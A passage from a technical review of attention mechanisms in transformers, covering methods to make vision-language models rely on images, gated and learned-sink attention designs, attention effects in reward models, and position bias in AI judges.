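SPAR thus made the model more cautious, and it missed 111 more objects that were there. Caution alone would probably have made it miss even more. Under a standard statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, avoiding as many false answers just by requiring stronger evidence would leave about 990 correct ones. SPAR therefore also seems to have improved the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

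Yin, Si and Wang criticized contrastive decoding, the family of methods that includes VCD, on similar grounds in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025). They argued that its gains on POPE come from pushing answers in one direction and from a constraint that makes random sampling behave like greedy decoding. The second factor can be large. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the hardest POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.6 with nucleus sampling, a common form of random sampling, and 80.2 with greedy decoding, without any change to its attention. SPAR's baseline also uses random sampling.

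Baselines also differ between papers. VCD lowers CHAIR-S in LLaVA-1.5 from 47.4 to 44.6 in Yu and colleagues' test but raises it from 51.8 to 59.4 in the test by Sun, Li and colleagues. The best figures from separate papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

A model can't score better by being cautious on a multiple-choice test where it must pick an answer. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues used GaslightingBench, in which the user first asks a neutral question about a picture and then makes a false claim about the answer. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 24.7% after the claim. An instruction to rely on the image raised it to 33.9%, and adding SPAR raised it to 41.7%, while accuracy before the claim barely changed. This is better evidence that SPAR helps models use images. However, a model that ignored the user's claims would also do well, so a fair test also needs questions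 where the text is right.

### EgoArgus: when video and dialogue disagree

In *EgoArgus*, Tang, Liu and Yen (2026) built such a test for assistants that receive first-person video and a written dialogue. It has 6,978 four-option questions about real videos, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. They tested seven models, including Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Scenario | What determines the answer | Average accuracy |
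|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Video and dialogue together | 63.0% |
| Contradictory | Video, while the dialogue is wrong | 18.5% |
| Off-topic | Video, while the dialogue is unrelated | 41.5% |
| On-topic | Video, while the dialogue is related but uninformative | 45.2% |
| Text-grounded | Dialogue, while the video is irrelevant | 71.0% |

When the dialogue was wrong, models did worse than chance because they followed it. When Tang and colleagues removed the wrong dialogue, the accuracy of the four open-weight models they tested rose by 34 to 43 percentage points, to between 51.5% and 61.5%. The models could evidently answer many of these questions from the video.

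The model seems to distinguish video from dialogue before it forms an answer, but still relies on the wrong source. In Qwen3.5-2B, the representations of video and dialogue tokens were visibly separate by layer 12. A simple classifier could predict the model's eventual answer from its hidden state only 49.5% of the time at layer 15, but 94.5% of the time at layer 16.

Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies on Qwen3.5-2B. The first added the same offset to the logits of all video tokens during generation. The second, NaPO, is a form of preference training that uses pairs of responses, some of which are biased towards language or vision. The table shows accuracy in percent.

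| Scenario | ε = −10 | ε = −5 | Unmodified | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | NaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 36.8 | 67.6 |
| Contradictory | 15.9 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| Off-topic | 44.4 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 26.6 | 44.4 |
| On-topic | 47.7 | 47.5 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 47.5 |
| Text-grounded | 74.1 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 38.7 | 75.4 |

Moderate offsets changed little, and no offset solved the contradictory cases. The strongest boost to the video sharply lowered accuracy in the other four scenarios, including those that depend on the video, because ε = 10 raises a video attention share of 0.10 to 0.9996, leaving almost no attention for the question and its options.

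An offset of −10 removes practically all attention to the video, so it is more surprising that it did so little damage. Tang and colleagues applied the offset during generation, when the question's tokens may already contain visual information. Gupta and colleagues found such indirect routes in their blocking experiments. If this explains the result, boosting attention during generation also comes too late to change much of what the model has taken from the video.

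After training with NaPO, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on text-grounded questions and fell by 1.8 on multimodal ones. Overall accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.9%. Tang and colleagues suggest that such training may teach a model to follow language better without teaching it when to overrule the user.

The small losses in the table, including those after NaPO, might come from some other difference in the set-up, because the unmodified scores are from a separate comparison and the offset test has no run with ε = 0. In the four scenarios that involve the video, NaPO's scores are within 0.2 points of those for ε = −10, although the two interventions are unrelated. Offsets of −5 and 5 also give similar results, despite pushing attention in opposite directions. The collapse at ε = 10 is too large to be explained by a difference in set-up.

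In a second part, with 789 episodes based on synthetic video, models had to decide whether to step in, for example when a user is about to microwave a carton. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 14% of the safety problems and raised false alarms in 32% of the harmless scenes. Qwen3.5-Plus raised false alarms in only 11% but missed 30% of the safety problems. More caution thus meant fewer missed problems but more false alarms, a trade-off similar to the one on POPE. Tang and colleagues did not test attention changes on this part.

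### Speed and access

The methods differ widely in how much they slow generation. Sun, Li and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds per sample for greedy decoding, 3.4 for AIR, 5.3 for VCD and 25.0 for OPERA. SPAR raised the time per question in LLaVA-1.5 from 0.41 to 0.42 seconds. BOS Summary changes one row of attention in one layer and adds no computation during generation. Owl has to compute each token twice, which should roughly double the work, but Yu and colleagues give no timings.

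Some methods also need preparation for each model. Owl needs a set of hallucinated examples and different settings for each of the three models, and AIR needs labelled hallucinations to find its 20 attention heads. Too strong a correction can ruin the output. When Sun, Li and colleagues raised AIR's multiplier for image attention from 3.5 to more than 17.5, the model produced only repetitive text.

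All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so users of closed models can only change the prompt. On GaslightingBench, instructing LLaVA-1.5 to rely on the image produced about half the improvement of combining that instruction with SPAR.

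## Can architecture or fine-tuning produce more balanced attention?

Developers can change the attention block before training, or fine-tune a vision-language model to use images differently, rather than correct a finished model's attention during generation. Both approaches clearly change where attention goes, and the resulting models usually score higher. There is much weaker evidence that the change in attention causes the higher scores.

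### A gate on each head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention blocks. The best one multiplies each head's output by a gate:

gated output = head output × σ(xW)

Here x is the normalized hidden state of the query token, the one the block is updating. W is a trained matrix, and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A head has either a single gate or one for each entry of its output. Because the gate depends on the query token, it can let a head's output through for one token and suppress it for the next.

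In the earlier example with "The dog barked loudly", the sink on "The" shrank the head's output to 0.466 times its size. A gate of 0.466 would have the same effect without any attention on "The".

Qiu and colleagues tested a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion. The mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, so it uses about 2.5 billion parameters per token. The training data came from a collection of 3.5 trillion tokens, but the detailed comparisons of the larger model used only 400 billion of them. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

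| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, no gate | Perplexity, gate | MMLU, no gate | MMLU, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 15B | 400 billion | 6.03 | 5.76 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Dense, 1.7B, 28 layers | 400 billion | 7.50 | 7.40 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| Dense, 1.7B, 28 layers | 3.5 trillion | 6.18 | 6.13 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Dense, 1.7B, 48 layers | 1 trillion | 7.36 | 7.10 | 54.4 | 55.7 |

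Extra parameters don't explain the gain from gating. In the 15-billion-parameter model, one gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.79. Extra query heads lowered it only to 5.95, even though they added 201 million parameters, the same number that gating every entry added. In the dense models, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total parameter count constant. However, the gain was smallest in the longest training run, which is closest to how developers train real models.

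Gates also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, the 48-layer model without gates failed to train on 1 trillion tokens, while the gated one reached its best perplexity, 7.08.

### Lower loss without removing the sink

In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Variants of the gate show how much this reduction contributed to the lower perplexity.

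| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per entry | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| One per entry, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The shared gate left a large sink but achieved 85% of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that could not fall below 0.5 barely affected the sink and still achieved almost half of the improvement. Normalizing each head's output, with no gate, lowered perplexity to 5.85.

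Qiu and colleagues explain this through the matrices on either side of the gate. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, and two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. Any nonlinear step between them lets the head compute something that a single matrix can't. This explains why the variants that keep their sinks still improve. Results from Sun and colleagues also support this explanation, since gates removed most of the sinks in their 7-billion-parameter models but lowered perplexity by at most 0.1.

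The case for removing sinks is stronger on long inputs, though still indirect. Qiu and colleagues first trained models with and without gates on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two models scored almost the same on RULER, a test of long inputs (79.8 with gates and 79.5 without), so sinks did little harm within the trained range. The researchers then extended the context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the rotary position encoding. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Scores at 32,000 tokens also fell, to 72.9 with gates and 37.9 without.

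They suggest that the ordinary model relies on its sinks to adjust its attention, and that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes. A gated model that keeps its sinks, such as the one with shared gates, would be a good test of this idea, but the paper doesn't evaluate one on RULER. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that neither the architecture of these models nor the 128,000-token limit matches what developers now deploy.

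### A learned sink in the softmax

A simpler design keeps the sink but removes the need for a real token. Each head gets one trained number b, which enters only the denominator of the softmax:

weight of token j = e^(logit j) / (e^b + sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1. Suppose the example sentence had only "dog", "barked" and "loudly", with logits of 1, 1 and 0. With b = 2, their weights would be 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072, the same as when "The" acted as the sink.

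This is also a kind of gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the design is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by

gate = σ(ln(sum of e^(logit)) − b)

In the example, the sum is 6.44 and its logarithm is 1.86, so the gate is σ(−0.14), or 0.466. Because this gate is computed from the logits, it suppresses a head's output only when no token matches the query well. The separate gate in Qiu and colleagues' design can do so even when some token matches strongly.

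OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that both open-weight models have a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every head, which allows a head to "pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has only 2,304 of these biases. OpenAI doesn't report results for a version without the bias, so its effect on performance is unknown.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, especially in the middle layers, even though the model has a learned sink. The learned sink has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but can't add a constant vector to the output. The researchers suspect that the model needs a real token for that, which would mean a sink does more than switch a head off.

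Few developers have reported using either design. Besides OpenAI's model card, *ZetaGPT* (2026), which describes a small reference design, states that it uses Qiu and colleagues' gate. Reports about two better-known models come from other researchers. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) says that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate, which is plausible because Qiu and several coauthors work on Alibaba's Qwen team. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists MiMo-V2-Flash alongside gpt-oss as a model with a learned sink. Developers of closed models rarely publish such details, so outsiders can't tell how common either design is among the largest systems.

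### Fine-tuning models to use images

Neither design specifies how a model should divide attention between text and images. Three methods aim to teach this when developers turn a language model into a vision-language model or adapt an existing one: LACING (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2024, *Looking Beyond Text*), MaLoRA (Zheng and colleagues) and RAVE (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *RAVE*).

| Method | Change to attention | What training updates | Assumed cause of text dominance |
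|---|---|---|---|
| LACING | Separate softmax for image and text | Full model and a placeholder image | Far more training on text than on images, and a learned preference for nearby words |
| MaLoRA | Different key adjustments for image and text | Small added matrices | Queries match text keys better than image keys |
| RAVE | Learned term in the logits of image tokens | Model and the added term | Standard attention has no way to regulate how much goes to images |

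### LACING gives the image a fixed share

LACING computes one softmax over the image tokens and another over the text tokens, then adds the results:

output = (image weights + text weights) × values

LACING's image weights and text weights each sum to 1, so half of every head's attention goes to the image whatever the question is. If a head would normally give 0.10 of its attention to the image, LACING multiplies the image weights by 10 and the text weights by 1.1. Because the design itself puts more attention on images, observing this in the trained model doesn't show whether it helps.

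LACING's second part, which Zhao, Si and colleagues call soft-image guidance, adjusts the model's token scores rather than its attention. During training, a learned placeholder replaces the image 10% of the time. During generation, the model computes each token's scores once with the real image and once with the placeholder, then increases the difference between them, much as CausalMM does with its altered attention maps.

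The retraining of LLaVA-1.5 used the model's original data and settings, so the comparison with ordinary training is fair. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores with greedy decoding.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Separate attention only | 70.3 | 32.8 | 46.0 |
| Guidance only | 70.6 | 32.0 | 46.8 |
| Both | 72.2 | 33.5 | 46.9 |

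Separate attention alone improved two of the three scores, which is the best evidence that it contributes to accuracy. But LLaVA-Bench has only 60 tasks, which GPT-4 grades, and separate attention did not improve the score on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in a picture. Guidance also explains most of the drop in hallucination. The full method cut the share of responses that named an absent object from 46.7% to 27.9%, and guidance alone cut it to 30.4%.

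Zhao, Si and colleagues removed half of the image tokens in the deeper layers to test whether those layers used the image. LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench hardly changed (64.4 to 63.9), but the score of the model with separate attention fell from 70.3 to 10.5. They conclude that this model uses visual information in every layer. It does depend on those tokens, but a score this low looks more like broken output than missing visual detail. Half of the model's attention must always go to image tokens, so removing many of them may disrupt everything else it does.

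The proposed causes are also unproven. Chameleon, a model trained from the start on a balanced mix of text and images, shows less language bias than LLaVA, but the two models differ in other ways too. Zhao, Si and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't train the models needed to isolate the effect of training scale.

### MaLoRA adjusts the keys

MaLoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model and trains small matrices to add to its weights. Ordinary LoRA makes the same adjustment for every type of token. MaLoRA gives the key matrix two adjustments and a gate that mixes them:

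key = original key + α × (g × image adjustment + (1 − g) × text adjustment)

A small network computes g for each token, and α sets the overall strength. Training adds three terms to the usual loss. One trains the gate to recognize image tokens, another reduces the statistical distance between image keys and text keys, and the last preserves the relations among the image keys.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately on 14 image benchmarks. MaLoRA beat LoRA in all 42 cases, by a median of about 1.1 percentage points. One of the largest gains was on MMStar, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.0% with MaLoRA and 70.3% with LoRA. The MaLoRA score is inflated because they picked the best of 27 combinations of settings using MMStar itself. All 27 averaged 73.0%, still 2.7 points above LoRA, and even the worst combination beat LoRA.

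MaLoRA also worked in larger models than most methods in this field. On MMStar, it beat LoRA by 1.7 points in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and by 2.3 points in the 72-billion-parameter version.

If poorly matched keys cause text dominance, the loss term that brings the keys together should matter most. The ablation on WeMath, a set of maths questions with pictures, doesn't clearly support this.

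| Added loss terms | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 35.0 | 68.1 |
| Gate only | 36.8 | 69.9 |
| Key distance only | 36.7 | 68.2 |
| Gate and key relations | 36.7 | 69.7 |
| All three | 36.8 | 70.8 |

In LLaVA-1.5, training the gate to separate image tokens from text tokens gave nearly the whole gain, and the key-distance term added almost nothing to the other two. In Qwen3-VL-8B, that term had no effect alone but added 1.1 points when combined with the others. Separate adjustments may therefore help simply because they give the model more flexibility. The paper mentions a control with the same number of parameters, which could settle this, but doesn't report its results.

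Attention from text to images rose in most layers after training with MaLoRA. However, this increase is relative to the original model, and training with ordinary LoRA on the same image questions might raise it too. Image and text keys also stayed mostly separate. In an early layer, the distance between them was 0.44 to 0.93 before training and fell by only 0.03 to 0.18.

Adding irrelevant text to a question is a better test of text dominance. With such distractions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 71.8% of general questions about pictures correctly after MaLoRA and 71.0% after LoRA. On OpenPhish, a much harder set, its accuracy was only 5.2% after MaLoRA and 2.5% after LoRA, so the model is evidently still easy to distract.

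### RAVE learns an offset for every pair

The generation-time methods in the previous section add a fixed offset to the logits of all image tokens. RAVE learns a different one for each pair of query and image token:

new logit = logit + tanh((q · a)(k · b))

Here q and k are the query and key before the rotary position encoding, so distance in the sequence doesn't directly affect the offset. Each layer has one trained pair of vectors, a and b. Tanh keeps the offset between −1 and 1, so RAVE can multiply an image token's term in the softmax by at most about 2.7. It acts in a quarter of the heads and leaves the logits of text tokens unchanged.

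Leng and colleagues built vision-language models from Mistral 7B with the same data and schedule, changing only the attention. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks that depend mostly on reading images, such as documents and charts, and three that require more reasoning or knowledge. D-Attn, like LACING, treats image and text attention separately.

| Attention | Reading images | Reasoning | All nine |
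|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2 | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues' gate | 30.5 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| D-Attn | 32.2 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
| RAVE | 36.3 | 25.9 | 32.8 |

Adding RAVE to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already had extensive training on images, raised the average score by only 1.0 point over matched fine-tuning without it. It also made evaluation take about 17% longer, though more efficient code could reduce the extra time.

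Qiu and colleagues trained with the gate from the start, while Leng and colleagues added it to Mistral after the model's heads had learned to rely on attention sinks. The gate's poor result in Mistral therefore probably doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' findings. A design that works in pre-training may help little when added later.

RAVE increases the image's share of attention. At the first generated token, the share was 24.8% with standard attention and 39.6% with RAVE across 20 image-reading questions, and 12.8% and 26.1% across 20 reasoning questions. The offset can't directly account for all of this increase. An offset of 1 raises the image's share in a head by at most 24 points, and only a quarter of the heads have one, so the average can rise by no more than about 6 points. The other 7 to 9 points must come from indirect effects, such as differences in how the rest of the model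 trained.

It is also doubtful that the larger share caused the higher scores. The share grew by similar amounts in both groups of questions, but accuracy rose by 4.1 points on image reading and only 0.9 on reasoning. The matched training runs support the claim that RAVE improved accuracy, but they don't show why. RAVE may help mainly by choosing better patches within the image.

The ablations don't resolve this. Adjusting the weights after the softmax instead of the logits before it kept 90% of the gain, and applying RAVE during generation but not prompt processing kept 71%. Every variant scored between 31.9 and 32.8, a narrow range for results without error bars. A useful control would be a single learned offset for the whole image, which would raise the image's share of attention without choosing among patches.

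### The cost for text tasks

Rebalancing attention towards images could weaken a model's language ability, but none of the three main comparisons includes a text-only benchmark. On prompts without an image, RAVE's offset has no effect and LACING's text softmax works like ordinary attention, though training also changed other weights in both models, which could still affect their language ability. MaLoRA's text adjustment stays active on every prompt, including those without an image.

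The closest evidence comes from MaLoRA's tests on unfamiliar image tasks. After MaLoRA fine-tuning on WeMath alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse than the original model on five of ten other benchmarks. Its accuracy on DynaMath, another set of maths questions with pictures, fell from 36.9% to 33.1%. Ordinary LoRA lowered each of those five scores slightly more, so the losses seem to come from narrow fine-tuning in general rather than from MaLoRA's change to the keys.

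## Do reward models and AI judges inherit attention biases?

The methods in the previous section train a model on fixed answers. Training a model to suit human preferences usually requires a second model to evaluate its responses. This can be a reward model, which scores one response at a time, or an AI judge, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Both are transformers, so their attention could be biased too. The evidence that biased attention causes errors in reward models is weak, but many AI judges clearly change their verdict when the two responses swap places.

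### How a reward model scores a response

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its next-token output with a single number. The model reads the prompt followed by one response. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, only the output at the final token counts, and developers discard the outputs at all other tokens. The score is

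r = w · h

Here h is the final token's hidden state after the last layer, and w is a trained vector. Anything in the prompt or response that affects the score has to reach this one token through attention.

People or another language model mark the better response in each training pair. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

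loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the sigmoid, as in the gates above. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.31.

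The reward model reads each response separately, so it can't favour a response for coming first in the pair. Any attention bias has to act within a single prompt and response.

### "Attention hacking"

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that reward models attend too much to the end of the sequence. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with pairs of responses that people compared for helpfulness or harmlessness, then measured cumulative attention across ten equal parts of each test sequence. Attention rose steadily along the sequence when the model ranked a pair correctly, but abruptly near the end when it ranked a pair wrongly. Zang also masked progressively more of each sequence, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed steady until about 80% of the sequence was masked, then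 dropped sharply.

Zang blames the causal mask for preventing interaction with earlier tokens, but the mask blocks attention only to later ones, so the final token can attend to the entire prompt and response. Prompt tokens can't attend to the response, which may lose some information. On its own, the mask even tends to favour early tokens, because they have more routes to the output.

A preference for late text can also arise without a causal mask. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on inputs with several answer options, varying the position of the correct one. All five showed position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. The model built on DeBERTa, an encoder without a causal mask, strongly favoured the last option.

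If the mask were the main problem, reward models without it should do better, especially on conversations like those in HH-RLHF. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that such models with as few as 400 million parameters could compete with models more than 175 times larger on reasoning and safety, but performed poorly on conversation. The paper suggests that they may have lacked the fine-tuning that larger models receive, so this comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect either.

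The link between late attention and errors is only a correlation. Some pairs may be hard to rank for other reasons, and that difficulty may also shift attention towards the end of the sequence. The masking test also has a simpler explanation. Both sequences in a pair begin with the same prompt, so masking it removes nothing that distinguishes the responses. If a 400-token conversation precedes a 100-token response, the first 80% of the sequence is the prompt.

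In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the prompt more directly, using reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Removing the question changed the scores less than replacing it with another question or altering its numbers did. The models evidently use the question, since otherwise replacing it would affect the scores no more than removing it.

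The reward models could also choose between solutions fairly well without seeing the question. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no reward model was used. A solution often restates the important parts of the question, so a reward model may not need to attend much to the question itself. Low attention to the prompt is therefore not necessarily a fault, although a model that judges solutions on their own could reward a good answer to the wrong question.

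### Interaction distillation

Zang's remedy is to train the reward model to imitate the attention of a teacher model that has no causal mask. The teacher is DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It reads the chosen and rejected sequences together, so its attention map has four blocks, two for attention within each sequence and two for attention from each sequence to the other.

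The reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, still reads the sequences separately. During training, however, Zang takes the queries and keys from its last layer and calculates the attention they would produce without a mask, including attention between the two sequences. For attention from the chosen sequence to the rejected one, this simulated map is

S = softmax(Q_chosen K_rejectedᵀ / √d)

An additional loss term pulls the four simulated maps towards the teacher's maps:

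total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + η × ¼ × sum over four blocks of (‖teacher map − simulated map‖ / query length)

Query length is the number of tokens in the sequence that supplies the queries, and η sets the strength of the term. Results were stable for η between 0.4 and 1. The method adds about 5% to the training time per batch and 3% to memory use. It adds no time or memory use when the reward model scores responses, because scoring doesn't use the teacher or the simulated maps.

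To test the method, Zang trained language models by reinforcement learning with different reward models and had GPT-4o compare their responses. The table shows the results against a model trained with a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, averaged over five rounds of 100 samples. The win rate excludes ties.

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | 37 | 39 | 24 | 60.66% |
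| Harmless conversation | 42 | 36 | 22 | 65.63% |
| Summarization | 49 | 21 | 30 | 62.03% |

Counting each tie as half a win would lower these rates to 56.5%, 60.0% and 59.5%. Zang reports that the differences are statistically significant, but the standard error of each win rate is about 6 points if all five rounds used the same 100 prompts, or about 3 if each round used new ones.

The reward model also became more accurate at picking the better response on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Its average accuracy over six categories rose from 64.8% to 68.1%, with the largest gain in reasoning, from 61.4% to 67.2%. The best competing method averaged 66.9%.

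These gains don't confirm Zang's explanation, because the finished reward model still uses causal attention and scores each response without the other as input. Also, only the final token's attention in the last layer affects the score. The additional loss trains every token's attention in that layer, so nearly all the attention it trains has no direct effect on the score. The loss must help indirectly, for example by changing what earlier layers compute.

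The extra loss may also act partly as a general constraint that prevents overfitting. With a DeBERTa teacher that had no fine-tuning on sentence pairs, the win rates in conversation were still 54.1% and 61.3%. Training on random or causally masked attention maps would help separate these explanations, but Zang doesn't report such a control. Attention between the responses, which a standard reward model lacks, contributed less than attention within each sequence. Leaving out the maps between sequences reduced the two conversational win rates by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 8.3 points for the maps within each sequence.

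Fein and colleagues corrected position bias without changing attention. They averaged the final hidden states of two contrasting sets of inputs, took the difference as the direction p that encodes the bias, and removed it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This significantly reduced the effect of position in three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

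### Judges that read both responses

An AI judge usually receives both responses in one prompt, so their order can influence its verdict directly. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 534 response pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct labels. Swapping the responses changed between 31.5% and 50.4% of the verdicts. Random variation can't explain this, because repeating the original order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47 of them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

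A judge can often change its verdict when the two responses are swapped without favouring either position overall. If it picks whichever response comes first in 20% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 20%, the two effects cancel out. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this overall preference by showing 21 judges every pair in both orders. The table shows how far one position's win rate was from 50% for some of these judges on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, in March and April 2026.

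| Judge | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 |

Stronger judges tended to have less position bias, but GPT-5.4 had more than its smaller version. The two most biased judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B, were also highly consistent when they judged the same prompts again, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge lacks position bias. GPT-4o's position preference could have affected Zang's results, since the paper's main text doesn't state whether GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders.

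A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show more on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of summaries. Among the pairs where its preference changed with the order, it picked whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one. The content of the responses also matters. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but order affected their verdicts when only one answer displayed citations.

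Order may matter less for overall rankings. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, swapped the order of the agents in two pairs, and all five metrics still favoured the same agent in each pair.

### Judging each pair twice

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. The Bradley-Terry model shows why this can work. Researchers can represent an order effect as an extra term, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to the 1970s:

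P(first response wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + b)

A positive b favours whichever response comes first. Suppose response A is better by 0.3 and b is 0.5. A's probability of winning is σ(0.8), or 0.69, when it comes first and σ(−0.2), or 0.45, when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average of 0.8 and −0.2 is 0.3, the true difference. Averaging works even if b varies between pairs, as long as it is the same for both orders of each pair.

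Many judges return only a verdict, however, and developers often treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. This can leave much of the data without a winner. In *WARP* (2026), which evaluated generated answers this way, 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended in ties. These ties can still be useful. When the verdicts conflict and one response is objectively better, exactly one verdict is right, so picking one at random has a 50% chance of being correct. The judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were right 60–69% of the time on pairs where the verdict was the same in both orders.

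Judging twice also doubles the computation. Shaik and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict from the judge's hidden state, just before its first verdict, whether swapping would change that verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 85% of the time for Qwen3 8B but only 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't test how much computation this could save.

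Order bias can also affect reward models indirectly, when AI judges label their training data. If the responses are in random order, the bias mostly adds noise to the labels. But if responses from one model always come first, the reward model may learn to favour that model's style.

### Removing order from attention

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that makes a judge's verdict independent of the order of the responses without any training. Order can affect a transformer only through the causal mask and the position encoding, so PINE changes both.

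Normally, tokens in the second response can attend to the first response, but not vice versa. PINE lets each response attend to the other while keeping the causal mask within each one. It also reassigns positions so that when a token in one response is the query, that response comes last. For tokens after both responses, including the verdict, PINE first computes attention without position encoding, then places the response that receives more attention per token closer to the query.

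None of these steps uses the original order. The first layer's inputs, the token embeddings, contain no order information, and if a layer's inputs don't depend on the order, its outputs don't either. The verdict is therefore the same for both orders, provided PINE acts in every layer and head.

The table shows the percentage of reasoning pairs for which the judge picked the better response. The pairs come from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges. The midpoint is the average of the two columns before it.

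| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Midpoint | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize PINE's gains of 8 to 10 points over random order. But a random mixture of the two orders should score close to their midpoint, and in the first three models it scored below both orders. The paper doesn't explain this. Compared with the midpoint, the gains range from almost nothing to about 6 points. Across all nine models on the full benchmark, the median gain over the midpoint is less than 1 point.

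Wang and colleagues also compared PINE directly with averaging over both orders in two smaller models.

| Model and test | Averaging | PINE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 69.0 | 73.4 |
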